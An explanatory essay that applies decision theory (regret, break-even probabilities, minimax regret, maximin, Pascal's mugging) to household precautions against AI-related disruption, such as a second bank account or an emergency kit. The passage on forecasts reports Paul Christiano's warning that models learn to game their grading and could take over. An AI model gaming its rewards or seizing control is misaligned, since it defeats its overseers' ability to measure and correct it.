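# Low-Regret Actions for Individuals Facing Uncertain AI Timelines and Risks

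## What makes an action low-regret, and which futures it must cover

A low-regret action is a precaution that leaves a person little worse off if the future it guards against never comes and helps a good deal if it does. Planners who deal with floods, droughts and epidemics have used the idea for decades. It also suits artificial intelligence (AI), because experts differ by decades over when very capable systems will arrive and at least as much over how dangerous those systems will be. Individuals cannot settle that dispute, but they still have to decide what to do about savings, work, passwords and food stored at home.

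Opening a second bank account is a small example of a low-regret action. At the start of December 2026, Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said on BBC Radio 4 that he had two bank accounts and that other people should consider the same, so that a cyber attack on one bank would not cut them off from their money. Woollacott (2026), in *Open second bank account to protect against cyber attacks, AI minister says*, reports that he also called Britain's banks some of the best protected in the world. Downing Street described the suggestion as his personal view, according to IBTimes UK's *UK AI Minister Says Britons Should Have Second Bank Account* (2026). The advice does not depend on any date for human-level AI, and it hardly depends on AI at all, since a botched software update can also stop a bank's payments.

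### Regret, and how small is small

In everyday speech regret is a feeling. In decision theory it is a quantity: the gap, in a given future, between the result of what someone did and the result of the best thing they could have done. Write V(a, s) for the value of act *a* if future *s* comes about. Then

Regret(a, s) = [the highest V(b, s) among all available acts b] − V(a, s)

Regret is never negative, and it is zero for whichever act turns out best. Suppose, with invented figures, that opening and funding a second bank account takes someone an hour, which they value at £15. Suppose also that a week-long failure at their main bank would cost them £300 in late fees and emergency borrowing, all of which the second account would prevent. In a year without a failure, opening the account has a regret of £15 and not opening it has a regret of zero. In a year with a failure, opening it has a regret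 of zero and not opening it has a regret of £285.

An action is low-regret if taking it would cause little regret in every future worth taking seriously, and skipping it would cause large regret in at least one of them. Moving the family to a remote farm fails the first condition because, although it might help enormously in one or two futures, in the others the family would have given up a job and a school for nothing. Strictly, regret should be measured by comparing taking the action with skipping it, with the household's other choices held fixed. If the action were instead compared with the best one available, even opening a second bank account would cause enormous regret in any future where the best choice was to buy the right shares.

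Some precautions are worth their cost even if AI causes no disruption. A torch, for example, is useful whenever a storm cuts the power. Such everyday uses are a precaution's ordinary benefits, and a no-regret action is one whose ordinary benefits alone cover its cost. Whether an action is no-regret or only low-regret depends on circumstances. In the invented example, the account is worth opening if the yearly chance of a bank failure exceeds 15 in 300, or 5 percent. This is the break-even probability, the chance of the feared event above which a precaution is worth its cost. If ordinary software faults already make a failure that likely, opening the account is a no-regret action. If not, the case for opening it depends partly on the extra risk from AI.

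Low effort alone does not make an action low-regret. Eastern Eye's *Britons warned not to rely on one bank* (2026) advises customers to check whether two banks share a banking licence or technology systems before opening another account. Two brands that run on the same computers can fail together, so an hour spent opening an account at the second brand may protect nobody. Leaving it unopened would then cause no regret, even in the outage the advice is meant to prepare for. Opening it may even do harm if the customer feels the problem is dealt with and keeps no other means of paying.

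Advice can also pass every test but be of little use because most people have already followed it, so it helps to know a step's take-up, the share of people who have taken it.

### Where the idea comes from

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed regret as a guide to choice in 1951. Abraham Wald had earlier proposed choosing the act whose worst possible result is least bad. A household following Wald's rule would build a bunker if its list of futures included one bad enough for a bunker to help. The bunker's cost in peaceful futures would hardly count, because those are not the worst case. Savage instead proposed working out the regret of each act in each future and choosing the act whose largest regret is smallest. This method counts both needless preparation and failure to prepare for what does happen.

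Neither rule needs probabilities, which is a major advantage when nobody can agree on them. But without probabilities, anyone who assigns a large enough loss to a disaster can make the regret of having no bunker exceed the price of one, however unlikely the disaster is. Savage's rule is also odd in that adding a new option can change the ranking of the old ones, because regret is measured against the best act available. A low-regret action has to meet a stricter standard than Savage's rule sets. A bunker might have the smallest maximum regret on some list, but it doesn't qualify as low-regret because its regret is still large in most futures.

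The phrase "no regrets" entered public policy through the climate debate of the early 1990s. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 1995 assessment used it for measures whose other benefits, such as lower fuel bills and cleaner air, at least equal their cost, not counting the benefit to the climate. People planning for the effects of climate change then borrowed the term. Mending leaky water mains, for example, is worth the money whether the future is wet or dry. Installing a slightly wider drain while the road is already open is a low-regret measure because it costs only a little more and may save a street from flooding thirty years later. This usage is looser than Savage's, because a no-regret measure in the climate sense can still carry some regret in his if the money would have done more good elsewhere.

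Planners have since developed a wider set of methods for deep uncertainty, where people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities or the causal model. They usually test a plan against many possible futures and look for those in which it fails. Regional planners in Sacramento, California, tested their 2016 transport plan against 10,000 modelled futures that combined different fuel prices, vehicle efficiencies and travel habits. A plan that performs acceptably in nearly all futures may be preferable to one that performs very well in the expected future but fails in similar ones.

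Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a synthesis of published forecasts for the American research organisation RAND. Language models drafted the review, and the researchers directed and checked the work. They advise planners to prepare for a range of possible futures instead of asking when the decisive date will fall. They separate investments that are worth making on any timetable from strategies that make sense only if AI arrives early, or only if it arrives late. The advice is for governments, investors, laboratories and research funders, all of whom can diversify more widely than a family can, but the same distinction applies to a family's choices.

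In the same review, Sarma and colleagues also warn that a common argument for precaution can justify almost any amount of spending if pushed far enough. The argument, which they acknowledge has merit, is that being caught unprepared is far worse than preparing too much. The losses from over-preparing are also easy to overlook because they are largely things that never happened. In a household, these might be a course nobody took or a holiday nobody booked. To guard against over-preparing, the definition requires that regret stay small in every future, not just that an action help a great deal if the worst happens.

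### Four futures

All of this requires a list of futures. Four are enough for a household, provided they differ in what private action can achieve: gradual change, survivable disruption, rapid economic transformation, and a catastrophe that private preparation can't help anyone survive.

Under gradual change, AI spreads through working life at a pace that employers, schools and governments can more or less follow. The technology itself may still advance quickly. Those whom Sarma and colleagues call economic skeptics may accept early dates for very capable AI and still expect factories, regulators and office routines to delay its effects until the 2040s or later. Electricity was similarly slow to have an effect in American manufacturing, which took two to four decades after first adopting it to show productivity gains across the sector. This precedent may not hold for AI, since software spreads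 faster than wiring, and ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months of its launch. In a gradual future, actions bring only their ordinary benefits, so the worthwhile ones are no-regret actions such as saving for a broken boiler and looking after one's health.

A survivable disruption is a serious AI-related event, such as a long outage, mass fraud or an epidemic, in which private preparation changes how a household fares. For example, if a bank is down for a week, a customer with money at a second, independent bank can still buy food without borrowing.

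In a rapid economic transformation, AI takes over a large share of paid work within a few years and changes wages, prices and property values. Financial slack and skills that transfer between jobs help in this future, while stored water does not. Owning shares in companies that gain from the change may help, but a transformation deep enough to make capital very valuable might also lead governments to tax or redistribute it.

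The remaining future is catastrophe, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI systems that leaves nobody a safe place to retreat to. If nothing a person does privately changes the outcome, the only regret is the money spent on preparing, so this future gives no reason to stock a cellar with food. It does give a strong reason to make the catastrophe less likely, through politics, donations or a choice of career. The regret formula misses the value of such efforts because it takes the future as given and measures only how well each act does in it. Their value depends on how much they change the odds and how much is at stake for everyone. One person's effect on the odds is tiny and the stakes are enormous, which is why people who agree about the danger can disagree about whether their own contribution is worth making. A possible catastrophe may also be a reason not to wait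 twenty years to do the things that make life good, though most of those have ordinary benefits anyway.

Of the four futures, survivable disruption is the one in which the usual household preparation (supplies, backups and spare means of payment) chiefly matters. It makes no difference in catastrophe and little in rapid transformation, and under gradual change it has only its ordinary benefit.

The conclusion is partly true by definition, because any disaster in which a cellar would help counts as survivable disruption. That includes an engineered epidemic that killed a large part of the population, if families able to stay at home for some weeks did better than the rest. But the definition doesn't establish how likely such events are. If they were vanishingly rare, nobody would need to act on the argument, though it would still be sound.

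There is some evidence that they are not so rare. Woollacott reports that Britain's Financial Conduct Authority recorded more cyber incidents in October 2026 than in any other month of the past eighteen, 52 percent above the previous high in May 2025. In late November, an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions left online services for pensions and benefits unavailable. The incident figures do not measure severity or show how many of the attackers used AI. Narayan had gone further in October, when he called a major AI cyber attack on the country inevitable (Ingham, 2026, *AI minister Kanishka Narayan says major UK cyberattack is inevitable*). It is hard to plan around a prediction that gives no date or size, but a family whose benefit payment fails to arrive has the same problem whether or not the attackers used AI.

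The four futures can also follow one another. A decade of gradual change could include several bad outages, and a rapid transformation could begin with a wave of fraud. So preparing for disruption does not require assuming that the other three futures won't happen.

### How far the forecasts differ

Which of these futures deserves most attention depends partly on timelines, which are forecasts of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. A timeline is better expressed as a spread of dates than as a single year. The level is usually artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across nearly all mental work. Definitions vary, and Sarma and colleagues use the term for systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level, across a wide range of fields.

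Two recent statements show how wide the range is. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) reports the answers of AI experts and superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, gave a much more urgent warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto (reported that month in Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*). The table compares both with older figures from the review by Sarma and colleagues.

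| Forecaster and date | What the forecast measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, April and May 2026 | AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens by 2100 | Median 2050 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, same poll | The same | Median 2047 |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Machines that outperform people at every task | Median 2047 |
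| AI researchers, same survey | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |
| Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, early 2026 | AGI by the platform's own criteria, a lower bar than many definitions | Median about 2033 |
| Paul Christiano, November 2026 | An AI takeover | "High risk" within three years |

Much of the disagreement comes from the middle column. Researchers who answered the 2023 survey expected machines to be better at every task 69 years before labour is fully automated, although the two descriptions sound similar. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to full automation requiring deployment as well as ability, but they also list the gap among the survey's framing effects, in which different wording changes the answer. A reader who saw only one of the dates would get quite a different idea of what AI researchers believe from a reader who saw only the other.

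The forecast dates also change. The 2047 figure had been 2060 in a similar survey one year earlier, and the Metaculus median was about 2070 in 2020. Some estimates have moved later. In late 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, changed his from about 2027 to about 2030. Sarma and colleagues treat the general movement towards earlier dates as a robust signal but any particular date as a weak one, because no forecaster has a track record on an event that has never happened.

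Christiano's warning is a forecast of a harm rather than a level of skill. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of for actually helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. His view and the experts' 2050 could both be right, because a system might seize control without first outdoing the best accountants and translators, and a median of 2050 leaves room for much earlier dates. But definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. Sarma and colleagues observe that researchers with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about both timing and risk. Christiano's "high" is also not a number, so nobody can convert it directly into a household budget.

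The table is more useful if each figure is matched to the stage of AI's arrival it concerns. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in widely used products; and when it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be correct. The economist's date matters most to someone choosing a degree. Someone worried about fraud or a cyber attack has more reason to care about when a dangerous ability first exists, and the review notes that dangerous abilities in hacking, biological research and persuasion may come before AGI on any definition. Preparing for survivable disruption therefore doesn't depend on an AGI date. Whether the right year is 2033 or 2050 matters a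 great deal when considering a seven-year professional training, but makes almost no difference to the case for a second bank account.

For steps that depend on the date, a wide range of possible dates is not in itself a reason to wait or to hurry. Waiting has option value, the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known. But every action has a lead time, which is how long before the event it must start in order to work, and the option has no value once it is too late to start. Lead times range from perhaps an afternoon for opening an account to years for retraining as a nurse. A middle course between waiting and acting now is to set a tripwire, an observable event, written down in advance, that triggers a planned step. A translator might decide today that if her agency cuts its rates twice in one year, she will apply for the nursing course that autumn.

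## How to judge whether a precaution is worth its cost

In the previous section's invented example, a second bank account was worth opening if the yearly chance of a bank failure was above 5 percent. A household can do the same calculation for any precaution it can roughly price. It starts with what it can find out, such as what an emergency kit costs, and estimates the likelihood of a disruption last, when a rough answer is often enough.

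### The break-even sum

The first step is to estimate the precaution's full yearly cost, C, which includes the purchase price spread over the years the item will last, the hours spent choosing and maintaining it, and any worry it causes. Worry counts even though it is hard to price, and so does the time a family spends if it rehearses for disaster every weekend.

Subtracting a year's ordinary benefit, B, then leaves the net cost, C − B. If this is zero or less, the action is no-regret and no further calculation is needed.

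The next quantity to estimate is D, the loss that the precaution would avoid in a disruption. This is often less than the whole loss. If an outage would cost a household £800 and a kit would save £500 of that, D is £500. If the kit also had a one-in-five chance of failing because its batteries were flat, D would be £400.

If the yearly chance of disruption is p, the precaution brings in B every year and an average of pD on top. It is worth having when B + pD is greater than C, so the break-even probability is

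p* = (C − B) / D

Meteorologists use a version of this, called the cost-loss ratio, to advise whether a snow forecast justifies gritting the roads.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency kit costs £150 and lasts five years, so that C is £30 a year. Everyday uses of the torch and first-aid supplies are worth £15 a year, and the kit would save £500 in a serious disruption. The break-even probability is (30 − 15)/500, or 3 percent a year, which is about one disruption every 33 years. The household only needs to know whether the true chance is plausibly above 3 percent. A later section covers what real kits contain.

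It is easy to count ordinary power cuts twice. They can go into B, as they do here, or into p, as ordinary bank faults did in the earlier example, but not into both. Forecasts also often cover several years, and people can mistake their probabilities for annual ones. A 15 percent chance over five years is only about 3.2 percent a year, which would barely justify the kit.

### Which figure matters most

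The table shows what happens to the kit's break-even probability when one figure changes and the other two stay the same.

| Figure changed | Halved | As given | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost (£30) | 0% | 3% | 9% |
| Ordinary benefit (£15) | 4.5% | 3% | 0% |
| Loss avoided (£500) | 6% | 3% | 1.5% |

Doubling the cost triples the break-even, because the ordinary benefit stays the same and all of the extra £30 is added to the net cost. Small costs that people forget can therefore matter a lot. An hour a year spent checking dates and batteries, valued at £15, would raise the break-even to 6 percent. A kit that lasted three years instead of five would have a break-even of 7 percent, while one that lasted ten would pay for itself even if no disruption occurred.

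A given percentage change in the cost moves the break-even probability most, but a household can usually find out the cost to within a few pounds. D, the loss the kit would prevent, is a guess about an event the family may never have lived through. If D could be anywhere from £100 to £5,000, the break-even probability could range from 15 percent down to 0.3 percent, and the kit could be a poor buy or an obvious bargain. An extra half-hour is best spent estimating what the household would lose in a disruption and how much of that the kit would prevent.

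### Comparing the odds with the break-even

Governments have the same difficulty. Sunstein (2014), in *The Limits of Quantification*, describes how American regulators who can't measure a rule's benefits ask how large those benefits would have to be to justify the cost. Cass Sunstein is a legal scholar who, from 2009 to 2012, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. One of his examples is a 2014 rule requiring rear-view cameras in new vehicles. The Department of Transportation put the cost at $546 million to $620 million and the measurable benefits at $265 million to $396 million. It went ahead anyway, citing among other things the anguish of parents who reverse over their own children. But it did no formal break-even analysis, which would have shown how much the unmeasured benefits had to be worth to justify the cost.

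A break-even figure is of little use without something to compare it with, so Sunstein suggests looking for an upper or lower bound. In his example, a property company needs more than $800 a month in rent from each of some flats but can't predict what they will fetch. If worse flats nearby let for $900, the company can go ahead without a forecast. Someone considering a second bank account could use their bank's record in the same way. If the bank had failed for a week twice in the past twenty years, the past rate would be 10 percent a year, double the break-even. Two failures are thin evidence, but the account would be worth opening unless the bank had become much more reliable.

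Where there is no bound, Sunstein suggests borrowing a value from a similar case. American agencies value reductions in the risk of death at about $9 million per life saved, which corresponds to people paying $90 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk. By that standard, a safety device that removed such a risk for each member of a family of four would be worth $360. If there is no suitable value to borrow, the calculation still shows which fact is missing.

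In a later essay, *‘We simply do not know’* (2024), Sunstein considers cases in which people can agree on a range but not on the probabilities within it. A cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million is worth having if its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Similarly, a household that puts the chance of disruption between 4 and 20 percent a year should buy the kit, and doesn't need to know where in that range the true figure lies.

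If the range is 1 to 10 percent, the break-even point falls inside it, so the calculation can't show whether the kit is worth buying. But little money is at stake. The kit's expected gain in pounds is 500p − 15 a year, so buying it loses £10 a year on average if the true chance is 1 percent and gains £35 if it is 10 percent. Similar uncertainty about a £30,000 cellar would justify much more research.

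Households need some basis for choosing the range. Sunstein quotes John Maynard Keynes as saying that people who don't know the odds assume that the future will resemble the present, that market prices already reflect what is coming, and that the majority probably knows better. Households do all of this when they look up past outages, compare insurance premiums and ask what the neighbours have bought. Keynes thought such habits were liable to collapse, and very capable AI is the kind of new development that could cause this.

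Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for choosing between 10 percent and 60 percent as the chance that AI will cause horrific harm in the next fifty years. The choice hardly affects whether the kit is worth its cost. Spread evenly over the fifty years, 10 percent is about 0.2 percent a year and 60 percent is about 1.8 percent, and both are below the break-even. Smaller, more frequent disruptions would have to justify the kit.

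Intuition is a poor guide to chances this small. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) cites experiments in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss, and in which many regarded an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm as no worse than one with no risk. It may help to restate the annual chance over the kit's five-year life, since 3 percent a year comes to about 14 percent over five years.

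Some decisions are too small to justify this analysis. Sunstein takes from the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser the idea of picking, which means taking any option because finding the best one would take more effort than it is worth. Picking makes sense when choosing between two torches, for example. Some larger decisions, such as having a child, may change what a person values, and then nobody can reliably estimate B or D beforehand.

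### The fifty-fifty assumption in minimax regret

Low-regret actions are defined by regret, so regret might also seem a natural basis for deciding how much to spend. This is the kit's regret table.

| | No disruption | Disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the kit | £15 | £0 | £15 |
| Don't buy it | £0 | £485 | £485 |

In a quiet year, the buyer regrets the £15 net cost. In a disruption, someone without a kit loses £500 but has saved £15, so the regret is £485. Under Savage's minimax regret rule, the household therefore buys the kit.

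The trouble becomes clear if N stands for any net cost. Buying has a largest regret of N and not buying has a largest regret of D − N, so the household buys when

N < D − N, or N < D/2

Dividing by D turns this into p* < 50 percent. With two acts and two futures, a household that follows minimax regret therefore makes the same choice as one that maximises expected value and believes disruption has a 50 percent chance every year. That is a very high probability to assume, even though the rule doesn't require the household to state one.

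This does no harm with the kit, since 3 percent is far below 50. But suppose the household is offered a fully serviced kit that has a net cost of £240 a year and would prevent the same £500 loss. The largest possible regret is £240 from buying it and £260 from refusing it, so the household buys it. If the true chance of disruption is 3 percent, the household pays £240 a year to save an average of £15.

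Bonanno (2021), in *Minimax regret with imperfect ex-post knowledge of the state*, considers a less pessimistic version of the rule that gives some weight to each act's smallest regret as well as its largest. This doesn't solve the problem here, because every act is the best one in some future, so all the smallest regrets are zero and the ranking stays the same.

Bonanno writes mainly about people who never find out how the alternative would have turned out. He describes an experiment by Richard Larrick and Terry Boles in which job recruits negotiated a signing bonus. The recruits were more willing to accept a low offer if accepting it meant never learning what their best alternative was worth. Bonanno proposes counting regret only when people know they would have done better by acting differently.

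This matters a lot for protection that works unseen. Someone who pays for a service that silently blocks fraud can't tell whether a fraudster tried anything that year. If the money was wasted, they never find out, so on Bonanno's definition they never regret spending it. Going without the service can still lead to regret, so a household using his version of the rule would pay any net cost below the full £500 a year for it. This may help explain why people keep such subscriptions, but following the rule here would be a bad decision, which is a reason to calculate regret from results rather than from how people expect to feel.

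The rule's other fault is that adding an option can reverse the ranking of the existing ones. Suppose the household can choose only one of three options, and the third is a speculative fund that would gain £480 in a quiet year but leave the household £1,500 worse off in a disruption.

| | Regret with no disruption | Regret in a disruption | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the kit | £495 | £0 | £495 |
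| Do nothing | £480 | £485 | £485 |
| Speculative fund | £0 | £1,485 | £1,485 |

The household now does nothing, although it preferred the kit by a wide margin before anyone mentioned the fund. The fund ranks last, and nothing about the kit or the disruption has changed. Szpiro, in *Lemon Tart or Ice Cream?*, retells a story about the same Sidney Morgenbesser, who ordered lemon tart in a restaurant that also offered apple pie. When the waiter came back to say there was also ice cream, Morgenbesser switched to apple pie. His switch violates a principle that the University of Washington's *Decisions Under Ignorance*, a set of student exercises, calls Chernoff's condition: something worth choosing from a long list should still be worth choosing from a shorter list that includes it.

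Comparing each action only with skipping it, as the previous section recommended, keeps the fund out of the table. But a comparison of two options still relies on the fifty-fifty assumption. While a regret table is a good way to see what a household could lose by acting or not acting, the break-even probability is a much better guide to how much it should pay.

### Other rules applied to the same kit

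The amount worth paying to avoid a £500 loss varies widely under other decision rules. The table shows the highest net yearly cost a household would accept under each rule if the only possible outcomes were disruption and no disruption.

| Rule | How the household chooses | Most it would pay a year |
|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, with a 3% chance | Weighs each result by its probability and by how much it matters | About £15 |
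| Robust satisficing, with a £200 limit | Looks for an act that keeps losses tolerable in every future | £200 |
| Equal weights | Treats both futures as equally likely | £250 |
| Minimax regret | Makes the largest regret as small as possible | £250 |
| Maximin | Makes the worst result as good as possible | £500 |

Equal weights and minimax regret give the same answer only because there are two futures. With the previous section's four futures, survivable disruption would have a weight of one quarter, so a household using equal weights would pay no more than £125. Under minimax regret it would still pay £250. With more scenarios, different rules can favour different options. In an example from University of Milan lecture slides, with four options and four scenarios, the option with the lowest average cost is neither the safest in the worst case nor the cheapest in the best. Sunstein calls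 equal weighting essentially arbitrary, because someone who knows nothing about the probabilities has no reason to think they are equal. A household using equal weights could also change the answer just by splitting one future into two.

Maximin, Wald's rule from the previous section, would justify paying almost £500 a year to prevent a £500 loss. That seems absurd when the risk is 3 percent, but the rule's defenders recommend it only in special conditions. In *‘We simply do not know’*, Sunstein sets out the three that the political philosopher John Rawls proposed: nobody can put reliable probabilities on the outcomes, the chooser cares little about what playing safe gives up, and the alternatives could have a hardly acceptable outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines one option that leads to either $100 or a bullet, and another that leads to either $50 or a slap on the wrist. With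 no idea of the odds, few people would risk the bullet for an extra $50. Gardiner adds that the worst case has to be realistic.

The £15 kit comes close to meeting these conditions, but so does almost anything that is nearly free. Sunstein acknowledges that this makes the argument for maximin look trivial. Where safety is expensive, following the rule can make people poorer without making them much safer. He imagines a society that faces several possible catastrophes with unknown odds, as well as other very bad events, some of them 90 percent likely. If it pays to remove even one of the catastrophes, it may have no money left to deal with the very likely events. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, says the rule is generally a "terrible idea" for regulation, but he makes exceptions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable.

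Maximin also stops working if the list of futures includes a catastrophe that nobody survives. The worst result is then the same with or without the kit, so the rule gives no reason to buy it.

Robust satisficing means choosing the act that achieves an acceptable result across the widest range of futures. Suppose a family could absorb a loss of £200 in a year without borrowing. In a disruption, going without a kit would push its losses past that limit and buying one wouldn't, so the family buys the kit. A family that could absorb £600 would stay within its limit either way, so this rule would give it no reason to buy even a £1 kit. The limit determines the choice, but it depends on rent and savings, which a family knows far more about than the future of AI.

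The rule is still a poor guide to how much to pay, since the first family would spend £200 a year to avoid a loss that averages £15. It works better for ruling out unacceptable plans. Sunstein cites experiments by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer in which most people, asked how a society should distribute goods, wanted to maximise the average as long as nobody fell below a decent minimum. A household could likewise first rule out any plan that might leave it unable to pay the rent, then choose among the rest by expected value.

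### Losses that would ruin a household

Expected value treats a £15,000 loss as exactly thirty times as bad as a £500 one. For a family with £20,000 in savings it is much worse than that, because the last few thousand pounds pay for food and rent and the first few thousand may pay for a holiday. Economists represent this with a utility function that rises more and more slowly as wealth increases. A common choice is the logarithm, under which each halving of wealth hurts as much as the one before. A household with wealth W that faces a chance p of losing D would then pay up to

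W × [1 − (1 − D/W)^p]

to remove the risk. The table applies this to the family with £20,000.

| Possible loss | Yearly chance | Expected loss | Most the family would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| £500 | 3% | £15 | £15.18 |
| £15,000 | 1% | £150 | £275 |
| £19,000 | 1% | £190 | £590 |

For the kit, risk aversion adds only 18 pence, so the simple sum is good enough. For the £19,000 loss, the family would pay about three times the expected loss to avoid it. This is why insurance can benefit both sides even though premiums also cover the insurer's staff and profits. The insurer spreads the risk over thousands of customers, so it can easily absorb a claim that would ruin one of them. By the same reasoning, phones and toasters are usually not worth insuring, because their owners can afford to replace them.

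The simple break-even probability is therefore too strict for losses that would take most of what a household has. A precaution that cost £275 a year and prevented the £15,000 loss would have a break-even probability of 1.8 percent by the original formula, but the family should buy it if the chance of the loss is above 1 percent. How far the threshold falls depends on the utility function and on what counts as wealth. A young nurse with few savings is much less exposed than her bank balance suggests, because she has forty years of earnings ahead.

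Alarmingly, if the possible loss is the whole £20,000, the logarithmic formula gives £20,000 as the price worth paying to avoid it, however small the chance.

### Tiny chances of enormous losses

The original break-even formula has the same problem if D has no upper limit. As D grows, p* shrinks towards zero, and any cost seems justified. A salesman who can't persuade a family that it is likely to need a shelter can still make the shelter seem worth buying by describing a worse disaster.

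Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has such powers and will keep his word. The 10 livres in the wallet are worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him an extra 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal would be giving up one happy day for an expected gain of 100. He is committed to maximising expected utility, so he hands over the wallet.

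A household thinking only of its own safety can reply that its losses are limited. At $90 for a 1 in 100,000 risk, a shelter that removed a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death from each of four people would be worth $3,600 a year. If the risk were 1 in a million, it would be worth $36. Once a disaster is bad enough to kill all four, the salesman can't justify a higher price by making it sound worse. He has to show that it is more likely.

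The general form of this reply is that utility has upper and lower limits. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows what is wrong with it, using the example of a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, and then keeps offering further swaps. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance by only 0.1 percent, so each seems a good deal. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket has less than one chance in a billion trillion of working.

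Beckstead and Thomas prove that every theory of such choices has at least one of three unattractive features. A reckless theory recommends giving up any sure thing for a minute chance of something vast enough. A timid theory sometimes rejects an enormous improvement in the outcome because its probability is slightly lower. A theory that is neither has to allow that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C. Limits on utility lead to timidity. If the limit applies to the total value in the universe, the importance of helping people here could depend, strangely, on how many good lives there have been in remote galaxies.

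These objections are more serious for charity than for shopping. Beckstead and Thomas doubt that the value of extra years of one's own happy life has a limit, and they find limits even less plausible for other goods, such as saving other people's lives.

Another reply is to ignore chances below some threshold. Regulators do something like this. American rules on toxic substances use cut-offs such as an added cancer risk of 1 in a million for an individual (Adler 2007, *Why De Minimis?*). However, any event can be divided into pieces that are each below the threshold. The chance that a cyber attack will empty a family's account at 9.14 on one particular Tuesday is negligible, but that is no reason to ignore cyber attacks. Beckstead and Thomas describe a version that avoids this problem by using the chance of an outcome at least as extreme, instead of the chance of each exact outcome. They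 still think this version leads to an extreme and implausible kind of timidity.

A more practical reply is that big claims deserve less belief. Pascal knows this at the start of Bostrom's dialogue. He puts his chance of getting 100 livres back at 1 in 1,000, but his chance of getting 20,000 much lower, because he doubts the mugger has that much money. He loses his wallet because he forgets this principle once the mugger starts talking about magic, and accepts a single probability for any promise, however large. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022), a friend similarly advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his own estimates of expected utility.

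Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made a statistical version of this argument in 2011. Suppose that the true yearly values of safety products follow a bell curve centred on zero, with a standard deviation of £100, and that the typical error in any claim is as large as the claim itself. The best estimate of the true value, for a claim of X pounds, is then

X × 100² / (100² + X²)

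On this estimate, a claimed benefit of £100 is worth £50, one of £1,000 about £10, and one of £10,000 about £1. Larger claims are worth less because they are more likely to be mistakes. The result depends on the bell curve, though, and the discount would be smaller if a few precautions were enormously valuable. Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging* describes a related proposal by the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky criticised it because it might lead people to dismiss such dangers even when they were probable enough to take seriously.

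Whether a precaution is worth its cost also depends on what else the money could do. Another stranger could make Pascal the same promise tomorrow, and keeping the wallet may have its own tiny chance of doing vast good. Unless Pascal has some reason to think the mugger's offer is better than all these alternatives, it gives him no reason to hand over the money. Similarly, a family that spends £5,000 a year on a shelter has £5,000 less for smoke alarms, an emergency fund and a new boiler when the old one breaks.

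Some philosophers accept the mugger's style of reasoning. Wilkinson argues that any chance of a good outcome, however small, is better than a modest certainty if the outcome is good enough. In his example, a donor with $2,000 can either buy bednets and save one life for certain, or fund research with a minute chance of creating infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson finds it counterintuitive to prefer the research, but he doesn't trust such intuitions. He cites evidence that jurors are as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. He also argues that people who reject his conclusion must let their moral choices depend on remote events they can't affect, such as what happened in ancient Egypt. In *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) examines Wilkinson's version of this kind of argument and Beckstead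 and Thomas's. He finds neither persuasive as it stands, because the general principles behind them conflict with the conclusion they are meant to support.

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) takes a position in between. Under Tarsney's test, people are required to prefer one option over another only if it gives them at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome, and a better chance of reaching some level. Pascal is free to keep his wallet, because keeping it gives him a better chance of having at least 10 livres' worth of happiness, while giving it up gives him a better chance of an astronomical reward. But this test alone can't settle whether to buy the kit, because buying it raises the chance of avoiding a £500 loss and lowers the chance of losing nothing. Tarsney replies that people are also uncertain about everything else that affects how well things go,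 and that taking this into account restores many ordinary judgements.

An AI catastrophe is not itself a Pascal's mugging if its probability is anything like the "high risk" that Christiano described. The tiny probability is usually the chance that one person's actions would make a difference. The EA Forum entry *Pascal's mugging* compares preventing such catastrophes to voting, where one person's chance of deciding the result is small but not fantastically small. The comparison weakens as that chance shrinks. In *Pascal’s Mugger Strikes Again*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, a stranger in a pub uses the long-term future of humanity to argue for a free pint.

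The value of a private precaution depends on the chance that the catastrophe happens and the precaution changes the outcome. Suppose a family thinks there is a 10 percent chance of an AI catastrophe during a shelter's lifetime, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that the shelter would save them if one happened. The chance that the shelter saves them is then 1 in 100,000. If that reduction in risk is worth $90 to each person, a family of four could justify spending $360 on the shelter.

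## What to do now and what to postpone

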